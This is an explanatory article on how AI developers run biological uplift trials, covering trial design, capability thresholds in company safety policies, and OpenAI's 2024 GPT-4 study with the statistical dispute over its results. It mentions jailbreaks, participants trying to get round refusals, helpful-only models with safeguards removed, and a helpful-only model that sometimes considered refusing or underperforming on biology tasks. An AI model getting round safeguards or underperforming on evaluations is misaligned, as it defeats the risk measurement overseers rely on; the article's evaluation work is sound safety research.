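# Biological uplift trials run by frontier AI developers: designs, results and use in release decisions

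## What a biological uplift trial measures and why AI companies run them

A biological uplift trial is an experiment that estimates how much an AI model would help someone plan or prepare a biological weapon. Researchers give two groups the same task. The control group can use ordinary resources, mainly the internet, while the model group can use those resources and an AI model. Uplift is how much better people perform with the model than with the ordinary resources alone. The models are large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and then answer questions or carry out tasks in writing. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published a trial of GPT-4 in January 2024, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, has since run several.

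Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives two reasons for the company's attention to biological weapons. First, a virus can spread far beyond the site of an attack, unlike weapons with local effects. Second, the material obstacles have shrunk because DNA synthesis has become cheaper and standard laboratory equipment easier to obtain. Lack of knowledge is therefore a larger part of what stands in an attacker's way, and a language model can supply that knowledge.

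*Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (OpenAI, 2024) describes two ways a model could increase biological risk. The model could widen access, so that more people can produce existing threats, or it could help skilled people produce new ones. OpenAI's trial studied only access. Both companies' safety policies make the same distinction, which largely determines whether a trial recruits novices or experts.

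### Why a test score is not enough

A benchmark is a cheap way to measure what a model knows. A program gives the model a fixed set of questions and marks its answers against a key, with no human user involved. Models now do very well on biology benchmarks. Anthropic (2026) reported in the system card for Claude Mythos 5, its published report on the model's abilities and risks, that the model scored 0.56 on a test of virology questions with images. Experts averaged 0.221 on questions from the same test within their own specialities.

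A benchmark score above expert level does not show that anyone with the model has better help than an expert could give. The benchmark supplies the questions, whereas a person with a project has to work out what to ask, notice when an answer is wrong, and decide what to do with a correct one. A novice may do this badly and get much less from the model than its score suggests. The score can also understate how much the model helps. OpenAI chose to test people partly because a human user can tailor prompts, correct the model's mistakes and follow up, and so may get better information than an automated test does.

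The choice of comparison matters just as much, because a model may produce dangerous information and still add nothing if a search engine would have turned up the same page. If the comparison group worked from memory, the measured uplift would include everything they could have found in a library. By early 2024 several research groups had shown that they could get models to share information relevant to biological threats, but OpenAI knew of only one study that had compared a model with existing resources, a team exercise by the research organisation RAND.

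There are still reasons to expect a model to help more than the internet alone. The internet is full of contradictory and misleading material, as Anthropic pointed out, and a website cannot help in real time when someone gets stuck in an unfamiliar process. Trials include a control group to test whether these advantages make much difference.

Companies also use expert red-teaming, in which specialists probe a model and judge how much it would help an attacker. These judgements can cover far more than a single trial task, but without a control group they remain opinions about uplift. An uplift trial directly measures the difference between participants who use the model and a control group, but it requires recruiting and supervising enough people for the comparison to be informative. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic used benchmarks, red-teaming and trials together.

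### How a trial runs

Researchers first decide whose abilities to measure. In most of these trials, a novice has at most basic science training, and an expert has a doctorate in biology or comparable experience. The exact definitions vary, and they matter because a "novice" with two years of laboratory work is a poor stand-in for someone with none. The organisers also vet applicants because the tasks are sensitive.

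Researchers then assign participants to groups at random. If volunteers could choose their group, the most enthusiastic AI users might all pick the model, and researchers could not separate the effect of their skill from the effect of the model. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so any difference in their results comes from either the model or chance. The model group may then get some practice. OpenAI trained its participants to get good answers from a language model and gave them time to ask facilitators questions, reasoning that an attacker would learn to use the tool properly.

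Both groups then do the same task under the same time limit. In written trials, which score answers or plans on paper, tasks have ranged from questions that take about half an hour to a plan that takes two days. Specialists mark the results against a rubric, which lists what a good answer must contain and how many points each element earns. In a well-run trial, graders are blind to which group an answer came from, so their expectations cannot bias the model group's scores. Some rubrics also count critical failures, which are errors that graders judge would make the plan fail in reality.

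The last step is to compare the groups, and here an invented example helps. Suppose graders mark a task out of 100. The control group has a mean score of 30 and the model group a mean of 45. The result can take two forms:

- difference: 45 − 30 = 15 points
- uplift ratio: 45 ÷ 30 = 1.5, written 1.5×

The uplift ratio is the model group's mean divided by the control group's mean, and it can mislead when reported alone. On a 100-point scale, control and model means of 75 and 90 differ by 15 points but give a ratio of only 1.2×. Means of 4 and 8 give 2×, though both groups failed the task almost completely. The control group's mean also limits how high the ratio can go. If the control mean is 30, the ratio can't exceed about 3.3× even if everyone in the model group gets a perfect score, and if it is 50, the maximum is 2×. Comparing ratios across trials with different tasks is therefore risky.

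The other difficulty is that the difference between groups could be due to chance. Suppose individual scores in each group vary a fair amount, with a standard deviation of 20 points. With ten people per group, the 95% confidence interval for the 15-point difference runs from about −4 to 34, so the data are consistent with both a large benefit and no benefit. With fifty per group, the interval narrows to roughly 7 to 23. Most company trials are small, so it helps to check the group sizes before the headline number.

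The two figures also don't show whether anyone produced a plan that would work. A model group could average 45 even if every plan in it contained a mistake that would make it fail. Anthropic therefore published counts of critical failures alongside the scores from its trials with novices.

### Why participants often get a model that does not refuse

The public versions of Claude and ChatGPT refuse many requests about weapons. If the model group used one of these, a low score could reflect either the model's limited knowledge or its refusals, and researchers could not tell which. Developers therefore often use a helpful-only model, which they have trained or altered not to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic gave trusted participants such a model to assess the most that the technology could do.

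Testing a helpful-only model also helps a company decide how strong its safeguards need to be. Users sometimes get round refusals with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat them, and a thief who copied the model's files could remove the refusals entirely. A trial with the safeguards in place would assume this protection before testing whether it is needed. An uplift figure from a helpful-only model therefore describes a worst case, and an ordinary customer of the released product should get less uplift.

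Testing a model with its refusals removed may still not show the worst case. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for tests on a version that almost never refuses, but it treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because users keep finding better ways to draw them out. Removing refusals completely is also difficult. Anthropic observed that its helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5 still considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of the biology tasks, though the company concluded that this did not significantly change its findings.

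### The policies that give the trials a purpose

Trial results can affect which safeguards a company applies to a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each published a policy that names capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company's own rules call for stronger safeguards. Evidence such as a trial result can rule a threshold out by showing that a model falls below it, or rule it in by showing that the model has reached it, but quite often it does neither.

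OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The current version dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) still described it as the foundation of its approach in May 2026. The framework sets two capability levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards against misuse before release. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

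Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began in September 2023 with AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 is a set of stronger protections, including tighter security for the model's files and classifiers, which are separate programs that monitor conversations and block dangerous ones. The company first activated it in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, as a precaution, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite released in February 2026, kept the ASL labels for protections already in use but stopped defining future levels by fixed lists of controls. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and another for novel ones. The company's system cards call these thresholds CB-1 and CB-2.

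Google DeepMind follows Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The framework's main biological threshold is a "critical capability level" that also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons (together, CBRN). In April 2026 Google added a lower "tracked" level for less damaging attacks.

| Threshold | Whom the model would help | What it would help them do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
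| OpenAI, High | "Novice" actors: "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | "create known biological or chemical threats" | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody, if the model works through connected equipment | "develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or complete the making of a threat "without human intervention" | Not given in the definition |
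| Anthropic, CB-1 | "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | "create/obtain and deploy" weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Not given in the definition |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Novel weapons work that would otherwise need one of a few "world-leading specialists" | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
| Google, CBRN uplift level 1 | "low to medium resourced actors" | Gain uplift "resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale" | No generative AI |
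| Google, CBRN tracked level | "low to medium resourced actors" | Gain uplift that creates a material risk of attacks with "significant but not severe harm" | No generative AI |

Several of these definitions compare the model with a world before modern AI, but a control group searches the web as it is on the day of the trial, which now includes search engines that answer queries with AI-written summaries. Unless the researchers block such features, the control group gets some of the benefit the trial is supposed to isolate, and the measured uplift shrinks.

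The CB-2 threshold depends on whether a model can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. An uplift trial may not show this, because a team that does better with the model than with the internet may still get much less help than a leading specialist would have given. Anthropic adopted this wording in May 2026. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to company terms, the earlier text concerned help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, which is closer to what an ordinary uplift trial measures.

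All six thresholds are described in words, without a score or an uplift ratio. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in much detail beforehand which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its newest model remains below CB-2, but fairly complained that nobody outside the company can tell what higher number would have changed that conclusion. OpenAI's policy sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, but only for the automated tests that every covered model must take. It classes human studies as "deep dives", extra investigations that an internal group of company leaders may request when it wants more evidence.

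### The main kinds of trial

Trials differ mainly in the participants' training and the length of the task. OpenAI's GPT-4 study used short research questions, which are easy to mark consistently but test each stage of the work separately. In Anthropic's 2024 and 2025 trials, novices had up to two days to draft a whole plan, so an early mistake could spoil everything after it. Its later trials used long written tasks for trained biologists, who are better at catching a model's errors and also start from a higher baseline.

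Laboratory trials score physical work, so they also test tacit knowledge, which includes skills that are hard to put into words and steps that written protocols leave out. A participant who can describe a procedure but not carry it out can earn full marks in a written trial but not in a laboratory trial.

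## OpenAI's 2024 experiment with GPT-4: design and results

OpenAI published its trial of GPT-4 on 31 January 2024, six weeks after the first version of its risk framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). Under the framework, a model was low risk if it was about as useful as textbooks and search engines, and medium risk if it meaningfully helped experts create a known threat. One way to reach high risk was to give the same help to anyone with basic training. The framework also outlined a test to tell these levels apart, in which biology professionals and undergraduates would do a writing task, some with a search engine and others with a search engine plus GPT, and OpenAI would compare the results. The outline was only illustrative and used "X%" in place of figures.

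The January trial followed the sketch closely. OpenAI hoped the trial could become a "tripwire", a test that would signal when a model needed more caution and further study. GPT-4 was already on sale, so this first run tested the method as much as the model. With 100 participants, it was to OpenAI's knowledge the largest human study of AI and biological risk information at the time. Amazon has since run a larger one, as Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) report in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*.

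### Participants and the two versions of GPT-4

OpenAI recruited 50 experts with PhDs in biology and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university-level biology course. It randomly assigned half of each cohort to a control group with internet access and half to a model group with internet access and GPT-4, which made four groups of 25.

The students were more educated and experienced than OpenAI had expected, with a median age of 25, so it declined to draw strong conclusions about students in general. OpenAI had wanted beginners, but its entry requirement set only a minimum, so people with several years of training could still take part. Amazon's later trial also set a maximum. Participants in its biology part needed one completed course in a relevant subject but could not have finished a degree in the field.

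The two cohorts also used different models. In the model group, students had the standard GPT-4, with the same refusals the public met, while experts had a helpful-only version that OpenAI called "research-only". OpenAI considered this version too sensitive to give to anyone outside the vetted expert cohort. Some press coverage missed the difference, including Bloomberg's *OpenAI says GPT-4 poses little risk of helping create bioweapons*, which described everyone with model access as using the unrestricted version.

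This choice makes it impossible to compare the cohorts cleanly. If experts gain more from the model than students do, it may be because they ask better questions and catch more errors, or because their model answers everything. OpenAI could have separated the two explanations by giving some experts the standard model or some students the helpful-only one, but it did neither.

The versions differed in more than refusals. In a sample of ten responses from each cohort, OpenAI noticed that the helpful-only model wrote longer lists (18 items against 10 in one case), gave more figures, and cited sources with web addresses, some of them invented. The experts in the sample also asked more detailed questions than the students. About half the students used language models every day outside the trial, and very few experts did, but OpenAI found no effect of this experience on accuracy.

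It is hard to say how much the refusals hindered the students. A search for typical refusal wording flagged 30 student conversations, about 10%, and 3 expert conversations, about 1%. When OpenAI used GPT-4 to classify the responses, the gap was much smaller, with problems in 28 student responses and 17 expert ones. Both counts include some technical errors, such as dropped connections. Neither count reflects the fair amount of time students spent trying to get round the safeguards, or the possibility that some asked milder questions to avoid a refusal.

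The models were assigned the wrong way round for the framework's purposes, because people with basic training, whose success would have pointed to high risk, had the restricted model. Their result shows what a student could get from the public product in 2023, and it may understate how much GPT-4 could have helped them without safeguards. Only the expert result comes close to a worst case.

### Five separate tasks

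The trial divided the creation of a biological threat into five stages, which OpenAI named ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes these as choosing a threat, obtaining it, producing enough of it, preparing it for use and dispersing it. Biosecurity specialists at the consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote one research task for each stage. Every participant did all five tasks in a random order, so that any improvement with practice would not favour the later stages.

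Gryphon based each task on a different agent and a different process, so that nobody could combine the answers into a plan for making a particular weapon. Matthew Walsh (2024) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the experiment used a single threat scenario, but OpenAI described five unrelated ones.

Splitting the work up also let OpenAI see at which stages the model helped, but it made the experiment less realistic. Participants began afresh with each task, so their scores provide little evidence of whether GPT-4 helped anyone manage a whole project.

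By contrast, according to Walsh, RAND's exercise had 15 teams of three each develop their own plan to reach one of four outcomes, and it needed many experts to judge such varied work. OpenAI was able to use two people to mark the answers of all 100 participants.

### How graders scored the answers

The trial had five outcome measures. Graders judged three of them, the session records supplied the fourth, and participants reported the fifth:

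- accuracy, from 1 to 10: whether the answer included all the key steps
- completeness, from 1 to 10: whether it included the practical detail needed to carry those steps out
- innovation, from 1 to 10: whether it found new approaches, including ones the rubric had not anticipated
- time taken for each task
- difficulty, from 1 to 10, as the participant rated it

Gryphon wrote a separate rubric for each task, with criteria drawn from a model answer. A Gryphon specialist with a PhD in virology and more than ten years' experience in assessing threats marked the responses. A second expert confirmed the marks, and an automated grader built on an OpenAI model provided a third check. The human graders did not know which participants had used GPT-4, but they may sometimes have been able to guess, since the GPT-4 group's answers tended to be longer.

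Participants who missed a preliminary step got no credit for the more advanced steps in that part of the rubric, and this rule had a large effect on the accuracy scores. In a part with four ordered steps, for example, someone who missed only the third would get credit for two steps, while someone who missed only the first would get credit for none, although both answers had three steps right.

The rule is sensible because a failure at a basic step would stop the real work too. It also means that the same gain in accuracy can reflect different amounts of knowledge. If a model supplies one missing early step, the participant can also get credit for several later steps they already knew. If the model gets an early step wrong, the participant can get no credit for their own correct work. Walsh pointed out that a low score therefore does not distinguish someone who made one early mistake from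 someone who knew nothing, and suggested that researchers look at where and why participants failed.

Gryphon wrote and marked the tasks, trained the participants and ran the ethics review. Its executive chair, Rocco Casagrande, is one of the trial's authors. In a statement to a US Senate forum in December 2023, Casagrande (2023) wrote that the firm had been working with leading developers since February, including on controlled experiments. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, listed four early studies of language models and biological weapons and found that Gryphon had taken part in three of them, by RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic. Gryphon's expertise was an obvious reason to hire it, but any weakness in its approach can affect every study it works on, so agreement between those studies counts for less than agreement between studies by separate groups.

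### Security, training and the control group

Many features of the trial's design were meant to keep the trial itself from spreading dangerous knowledge. All participants were US citizens or permanent residents and had passed a criminal background check. They gave informed consent through Gryphon's institutional review board, a committee that reviews the ethics of research on people, and signed non-disclosure agreements. They also took courses on confidentiality and on dual-use research, which has a beneficial purpose but could also be used to cause harm.

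Participants worked in live, supervised sessions of up to five hours. The experts, some of whom had the helpful-only model, came to a secure site where staff took their phones and a proctor watched their screens. OpenAI ran the models on isolated servers and allowed access only during the experiment. For security reasons, neither version of GPT-4 could browse the web or run code through its data-analysis tool. Participants in the model group could still search the web themselves and give the model what they found.

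In the training on language models, participants learned to ask for step-by-step reasoning, request evidence and watch for invented facts. The training also covered common jailbreaks, so the students had some preparation for the refusals they would meet.

The control group could use websites, online databases, published articles and their own knowledge. Using any generative AI, including AI features inside search engines, meant disqualification. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such evaluations, warns that people who avoid these features may still read online content written by a model, and that control participants can break the rules by using a commercial chatbot after hours. OpenAI's single supervised session left little opportunity for after-hours use, which is one advantage over trials that last for days.

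### Results

In both cohorts, the model group had higher average accuracy and completeness than the control group. The table shows the model group's mean minus the control group's, averaged over the five tasks.

| Measure | Experts, helpful-only GPT-4 | Students, standard GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (1–10) | +0.88 | +0.25 |
| Completeness (1–10) | +0.82 | +0.41 |
| Innovation (1–10) | No clear effect | No clear effect |
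| Time taken | No evidence of a saving | No evidence of a saving |
| Self-rated difficulty (1–10) | No clear effect | No clear effect |

The experts' gain in accuracy was about 10% of the scale's range, and the students' was about 3%. Accuracy rose on almost every task in both cohorts. OpenAI tested each measure on each task separately and, after correcting for multiple comparisons, found no statistically significant differences. It described the result as "at most a mild uplift", too small to be conclusive.

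For magnification and formulation, students with GPT-4 scored about as well as experts without it. This may not mean that the model turned students into experts, which is the fear behind the framework. The students' average gain was only a quarter of a point, so unless they gained far more than that at these two stages, the experts cannot have been far ahead to begin with. Perhaps general research skill mattered more in these tasks than a doctorate in biology. The student cohort was also unusually experienced, which may help explain the result and is why OpenAI warned against comparing the cohorts.

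The completeness scores also need careful interpretation. Language models tend to write long answers with many relevant details, but a person searching the web may find the same detail, recognise that it matters and still not write it down. OpenAI acknowledged that the higher scores could reflect what participants recorded more than what they had found out. Accuracy, which depended on including the key steps, is probably the better measure, though longer answers may have raised those scores too.

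Innovation scores were low in every group. OpenAI attributed this to participants using established methods they knew to be effective and having no need to invent anything, so the tasks were a poor test of whether the model could help with new ideas. Each task took about 20 to 30 minutes on average with or without GPT-4. Participants with the model did not find the tasks noticeably easier, possibly because dangerous information was easier to find online than OpenAI had expected, as their browsing histories showed.

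### Counting high scores

If a model helps only a few people, but raises their answers from mediocre to nearly perfect, the mean score may barely change even though the number of potentially dangerous answers rises sharply. OpenAI therefore also counted how many people in each group scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy. Only a 10 meant that someone had successfully completed a task, but OpenAI reasoned that scores close to 10 were also concerning.

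On almost every task, more people scored at least 8 with GPT-4 than without it, but none of these differences was statistically significant under Barnard's exact test, which compares proportions in small samples. OpenAI also counted the tasks on which each participant reached 8. Experts reached it on more tasks with GPT-4, and the increase was moderately large relative to the spread in the scores, but again not significant. A cut-off of 7 gave similar results. Cut-offs of 9 and 10 were of little use because very few people scored that high on any task except ideation.

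These comparisons rest on very small counts. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of the trial, pointed to the formulation task, where 1 of the 25 experts in the control group reached 8, against 4 of the 25 in the model group. This fourfold difference is a difference of three people. If GPT-4 had made no difference and the same five experts would have reached 8 in either group, random assignment would still have put at least four of them in the model group about 17% of the time. The result is therefore compatible with either a serious effect or chance.

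### Participants who ignored the model

Using GPT-4 was optional for the model group. A small but noticeable fraction of students and experts never used it, while some others relied on it entirely and recorded no websites. On average, people with the model opened fewer web pages per question, so GPT-4 replaced some of their searching. Students seemed to send it more messages than experts did.

OpenAI's results included people in the model group who didn't use GPT-4, which lowers the measured uplift. If the model adds one point for each person who uses it, and a fifth of the group ignore it, the group's average rises by only 0.8 points. Excluding the non-users would have been worse, because it would have undone the random assignment. OpenAI's figures therefore estimate the effect of having GPT-4 available rather than the effect of using it. OpenAI argued that this was realistic, since a real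 attacker might also underrate the tool and not use it.

### The limitations OpenAI acknowledged

The most serious limitation was the size of the groups. OpenAI conceded that with 100 participants it could detect only very large effects. With 25 people in each group, an ordinary one-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least roughly 0.7 standard deviations. If scores on a task had a standard deviation of 2 points, the model would have to add about 1.4 points to reach that chance, and the test would miss a true gain of 0.88 points more than half the time. The correction for multiple comparisons made detection even harder.

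More participants would have helped, but OpenAI had limited money and time and was reluctant to expose more people to the material. Each trial creates another group of people who have learned something about biological threats, and other developers would probably run trials too, so OpenAI tried to keep the number of participants as low as it could without undermining the experiment. A drug company can usually resolve a doubtful result by enrolling more patients, but in a trial like this one, a larger sample adds to the security risk.

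Several other limitations probably made GPT-4 look less useful than it could be. Access to browsing and data analysis might have improved its answers. Participants worked alone, whereas groups carried out some past attacks. The time limit may matter less, since 98 of the 100 participants finished and the median session lasted just over three hours. Still, people tend to stop once they have answered a question well enough, while a determined attacker could continue for weeks. Walsh reports that the experts earned $100 an hour. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that payment schemes try to match the motivation of a persistent attacker, which an hourly wage alone seems unlikely to do.

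Later work suggests that models help novices more when the models are better and the novices have more time. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices several models from 2025 and up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, and found them 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet. The tasks and scoring were different, so this figure can't be compared directly with OpenAI's.

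Other limitations suggest that the scores may overstate the real danger. The trial measured access to information, and participants didn't have to make anything. OpenAI thought that physical development could be a sizable obstacle, particularly for people with a student's level of experience. Because so much information was already online, it suggested that a lack of laboratory access and specialist skill was more likely to hold attackers back than a lack of information. At the end of 2024, Peppin and colleagues wrote that they knew of no experiment connecting better access to information with success at the later, physical stages.

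OpenAI also left novel threats out of the trial because it expected a model to speed up access to existing knowledge before it could help create something new. OpenAI could not be sure that its five questions captured everything that mattered at each stage.

### A tripwire without a threshold

OpenAI had planned a test that would act as a tripwire, showing with reasonable confidence when a model increased access to dangerous information, but it admitted that it had no threshold for triggering it. It did not know how large an increase in accuracy would be dangerous. The 8-out-of-10 mark was a judgement about individual answers, and OpenAI had not decided how many more people would have to reach it before the company should act. The right threshold might also change as developments in laboratory services and equipment made it easier to turn written information into a physical threat.

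In the December framework's example of a low-risk model, professionals and undergraduates did no better with GPT than with a search engine alone. Both cohorts in the trial improved on average, but the improvements were too uncertain to establish that GPT-4 exceeded the low-risk example, so the framework did not help interpret the results. From the trial alone, OpenAI could neither confirm nor confidently rule out a meaningful effect on experts.

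OpenAI asked other researchers to help decide how large an effect should count, and how to set such thresholds before testing a model. It also questioned whether statistical significance was the right standard. The usual tests guard mainly against false positives, in which researchers report an effect that isn't there. OpenAI argued that in a test for catastrophic risk, a false negative could do much more harm than a false positive, because the company would miss a real danger.

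## The dispute over OpenAI's statistics

Critics of the GPT-4 trial mostly accepted its scores but objected to how OpenAI decided that the gap between the groups might be due to chance. OpenAI had applied a correction for running many tests at once, and it conceded in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been statistically significant without it. Readers could therefore interpret the same scores as a null result or as evidence that GPT-4 helps people find dangerous information.

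### How the correction works

A significance test starts from the assumption that the model made no difference. The p-value is the chance, under that assumption, that random assignment would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. By convention, researchers call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05, so a test of a model that makes no difference still gives a false positive about 1 time in 20.

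Running more tests raises the chance of a false positive. OpenAI compared the groups on each measure, for each task and in each cohort. It did not state how many tests it ran, but five measures, five tasks and two cohorts, for example, would make 50. If GPT-4 had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 50 tests, a p-value must be below 0.05 ÷ 50 = 0.001 to count as significant. This keeps the chance of one or more false positives among the 50 tests at or below 5%.

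This guarantee holds however closely the tests are related, but the correction is stricter than necessary when they are closely related. OpenAI's tests were probably related, because the same people did all five tasks. An answer with more of the key steps will also usually contain more of the practical detail, so accuracy and completeness tend to rise together. If all 50 tests always agreed, they would amount to a single test, and 0.05 would be the right threshold.

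### What groups of 25 can detect

A stricter threshold lowers a test's power, the chance that it detects a real effect of a given size. For two groups of n people each, the smallest effect that a one-sided test has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly (z + 0.84) × √(2/n) standard deviations, where z is 1.64 for a threshold of 0.05 and 3.09 for 0.001. The table applies this formula to groups of 25, assuming that scores on a task have a standard deviation of 2 points.

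| Threshold | Smallest effect with 80% power | The same effect in points | Chance of detecting a true gain of 0.88 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | About 0.7 standard deviations | 1.4 | About 46% |
| 0.001 | About 1.1 standard deviations | 2.2 | About 6% |

At the 0.001 threshold, a test of one task would miss a true gain as large as the experts' average about 94% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, OpenAI would have needed about 64 people per group at the ordinary threshold and about 160 at 0.001. The lack of a significant result on any single task is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 made no difference.

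Larger trials have also lacked statistical power. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a laboratory trial with 153 novices, planned on the assumption that about 19% of the control group and 40% of the model group would complete a core sequence of tasks. So few people completed it that the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success.

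### The footnote

OpenAI's concession reads, in part, "if we only assessed total accuracy", with no adjustment for multiple comparisons, "this difference would be statistically significant".

Total accuracy can be statistically significant when the separate tasks are not, partly because its threshold is looser and partly because averaging over five tasks cancels some of the luck in each one. Suppose scores on each task have a standard deviation of 2 points, and people who do well on one task tend to do somewhat better on the others (a correlation of 0.3). A participant's average over five tasks then has a standard deviation of only about 1.3 points. A gain of 0.88 points is easier to detect against that smaller spread, with a one-sided p-value of about 0.01.

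The footnote leaves unclear which cohort OpenAI meant. It follows a passage about both the students' gain of 0.25 and the experts' gain of 0.88, and "this difference" could refer to either gain or to the result for all 100 participants. The blogger Ben Werdmuller quoted an article in The Verge that applied the phrase to all participants.

OpenAI was almost certainly describing the experts, either alone or pooled with the students. With 25 people per group, the students' gain would be significant in a one-sided test only if their average scores had a standard deviation below about 0.5 points, which is very little variation on a 10-point scale. The corresponding limit is about 1.9 points for the experts and about 1.7 for the two cohorts together.

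Walsh later wrote that the results would have been significant without the correction. This claim is broader than the footnote, which covers total accuracy but not completeness or the individual tasks.

### The case against correcting

Marcus argued that the Bonferroni correction was inappropriate for this trial. It guards against "fishing expeditions", in which scientists test many correlations with no prior hypothesis and report whichever one looks striking. OpenAI ran its trial to learn whether a language model makes people more accurate. One test of total accuracy would have answered that, and a single test needs no correction. Marcus thought OpenAI had made a real result look weak, though he guessed that this was inadvertent. He considered this the opposite of p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses until a weak result looks significant.

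The principle is sound for a test that researchers have chosen in advance, but it is less clear that OpenAI had chosen one. Its account lists five outcome measures without naming a main one. The stated aim was to find out whether GPT-4 improved access to dangerous information, and completeness is relevant to that as well as accuracy. Choosing total accuracy after seeing the results means selecting one of the two measures that improved.

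OpenAI could also have used a milder correction by averaging each measure over the five tasks and comparing the groups once per measure in each cohort. That would have made ten tests, with a corrected threshold of 0.005. The experts' gain in accuracy would be statistically significant at that threshold if their average scores had a standard deviation below about 1.2 points. The footnote alone is therefore not enough to determine whether the result would remain significant under a milder correction.

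Marcus also argued that a null result can't prove safety. A test may fail to find an effect because there is none or because the groups were too small, and with 25 people in each group, the second explanation is a serious possibility. This is the most important point in his critique, and it holds whether or not the correction was appropriate.

Researchers can still gather evidence that an effect is small. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends that they first decide how large an effect would matter, then run an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out an effect that large. OpenAI had no such limit to test against. If a gain of 1 point mattered, the whole confidence interval would have to lie below 1. The experts' estimate was 0.88, so with groups of 25 the interval would almost certainly extend past 1.

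Marcus also complained that OpenAI reported neither its p-value nor the test it had used. He was mistaken about the test. In its appendix, OpenAI named one-sided t-tests, which compare means and test only for an improvement, and said that Mann-Whitney U-tests, which compare the ranking of scores, gave the same result. In the main text, it named Barnard's exact test for the number of tasks on which people scored highly. The complaint about p-values is fairer. The appendix includes a table of p-values for those counts, but the footnote gives none for total accuracy, the result at the centre of the dispute.

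### Two calculations from the experts' results

The experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks. Marcus compared this to tossing five coins and getting five tails, which happens 1 time in 32, or about 3%. He concluded that the result was significant even by this crude measure.

Unlike five coin tosses, the five tasks were not independent, because the same 50 experts did all of them. If random assignment happened to put slightly better researchers in the model group, that group would tend to lead on every task, even if GPT-4 made no difference. The chance of it leading on all five depends on how strongly people's scores on different tasks are correlated. With a correlation of 0.1, the chance rises to about 5.3%, which is above the usual 5% significance threshold. With a correlation of 0.5, it is about 17%.

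An academic whom Marcus consulted pointed to a broader pattern, in which 9 out of 10 comparisons across the two cohorts went the same way. Chance would produce at least nine in that direction about 1% of the time if all ten were independent, and about 8% of the time if results on the tasks within each cohort had a correlation of 0.5. This is better evidence than the five coins, since the two cohorts were at least made up of different people. The academic also predicted that an analysis of covariance, which adjusts for measured differences between participants, would find a "massively significant" effect, but no one had run that analysis.

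Marcus's other calculation concerned the fourfold difference on the formulation task, 4 of 25 experts against 1 of 25. The 17% chance of such a split without any real effect is the one-sided p-value from Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts. The result is not significant even before correction, so the argument about Bonferroni does not affect it. The difference was also one of the more striking of several comparisons, and corrections are meant to discourage singling out such results.

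By the same arithmetic, the trial could detect only a large increase in the number of high scorers. With one success in the control group, the model group would have needed 6 successes out of 25 to reach p < 0.05 on Fisher's test, and 11 to reach p < 0.001. Barnard's test is usually a little more sensitive, but not enough to make up for so few participants. A model that raised the number of near-perfect answers from one to five would be alarming, but the result would probably not have been statistically significant in this trial.

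### False alarms and missed dangers

The correction is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own warning that false negatives may do far more harm than false positives here. A false positive might lead to another study or a delayed release, but after a false negative, a company could release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards.

In the earlier example of a single task with a true gain of 0.88 points and a standard deviation of 2, lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.001 cuts the false positive rate from 5% to 0.1% but raises the false negative rate from about 54% to 94%. A company that feared missed dangers more than false alarms would raise the threshold instead. At 0.20, the false positive rate would be 20% and the false negative rate about 24%. OpenAI's one-sided tests detect improvements slightly more easily than two-sided tests do, but the correction far outweighed that advantage.

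None of this justifies running dozens of tests and acting on any with a p-value below 0.05. With 50 independent tests, a harmless model would produce at least one such result about 92% of the time, so staff would have good reason to ignore it. A better solution is to name one main comparison before the trial, give it a lenient threshold, and treat everything else as exploratory. Marcus asked for something similar, a follow-up with more experts and a single preregistered test, which the researchers commit to in writing before collecting data.

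Vaccaro and colleagues also want researchers to report effect sizes, confidence intervals, and p-values with and without correction, so that readers can see what the correction changed. They recommend 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would matter for safety. In the running example, detecting a gain of 0.88 points with that power would take about 112 people per group, more than four times as many as OpenAI had.

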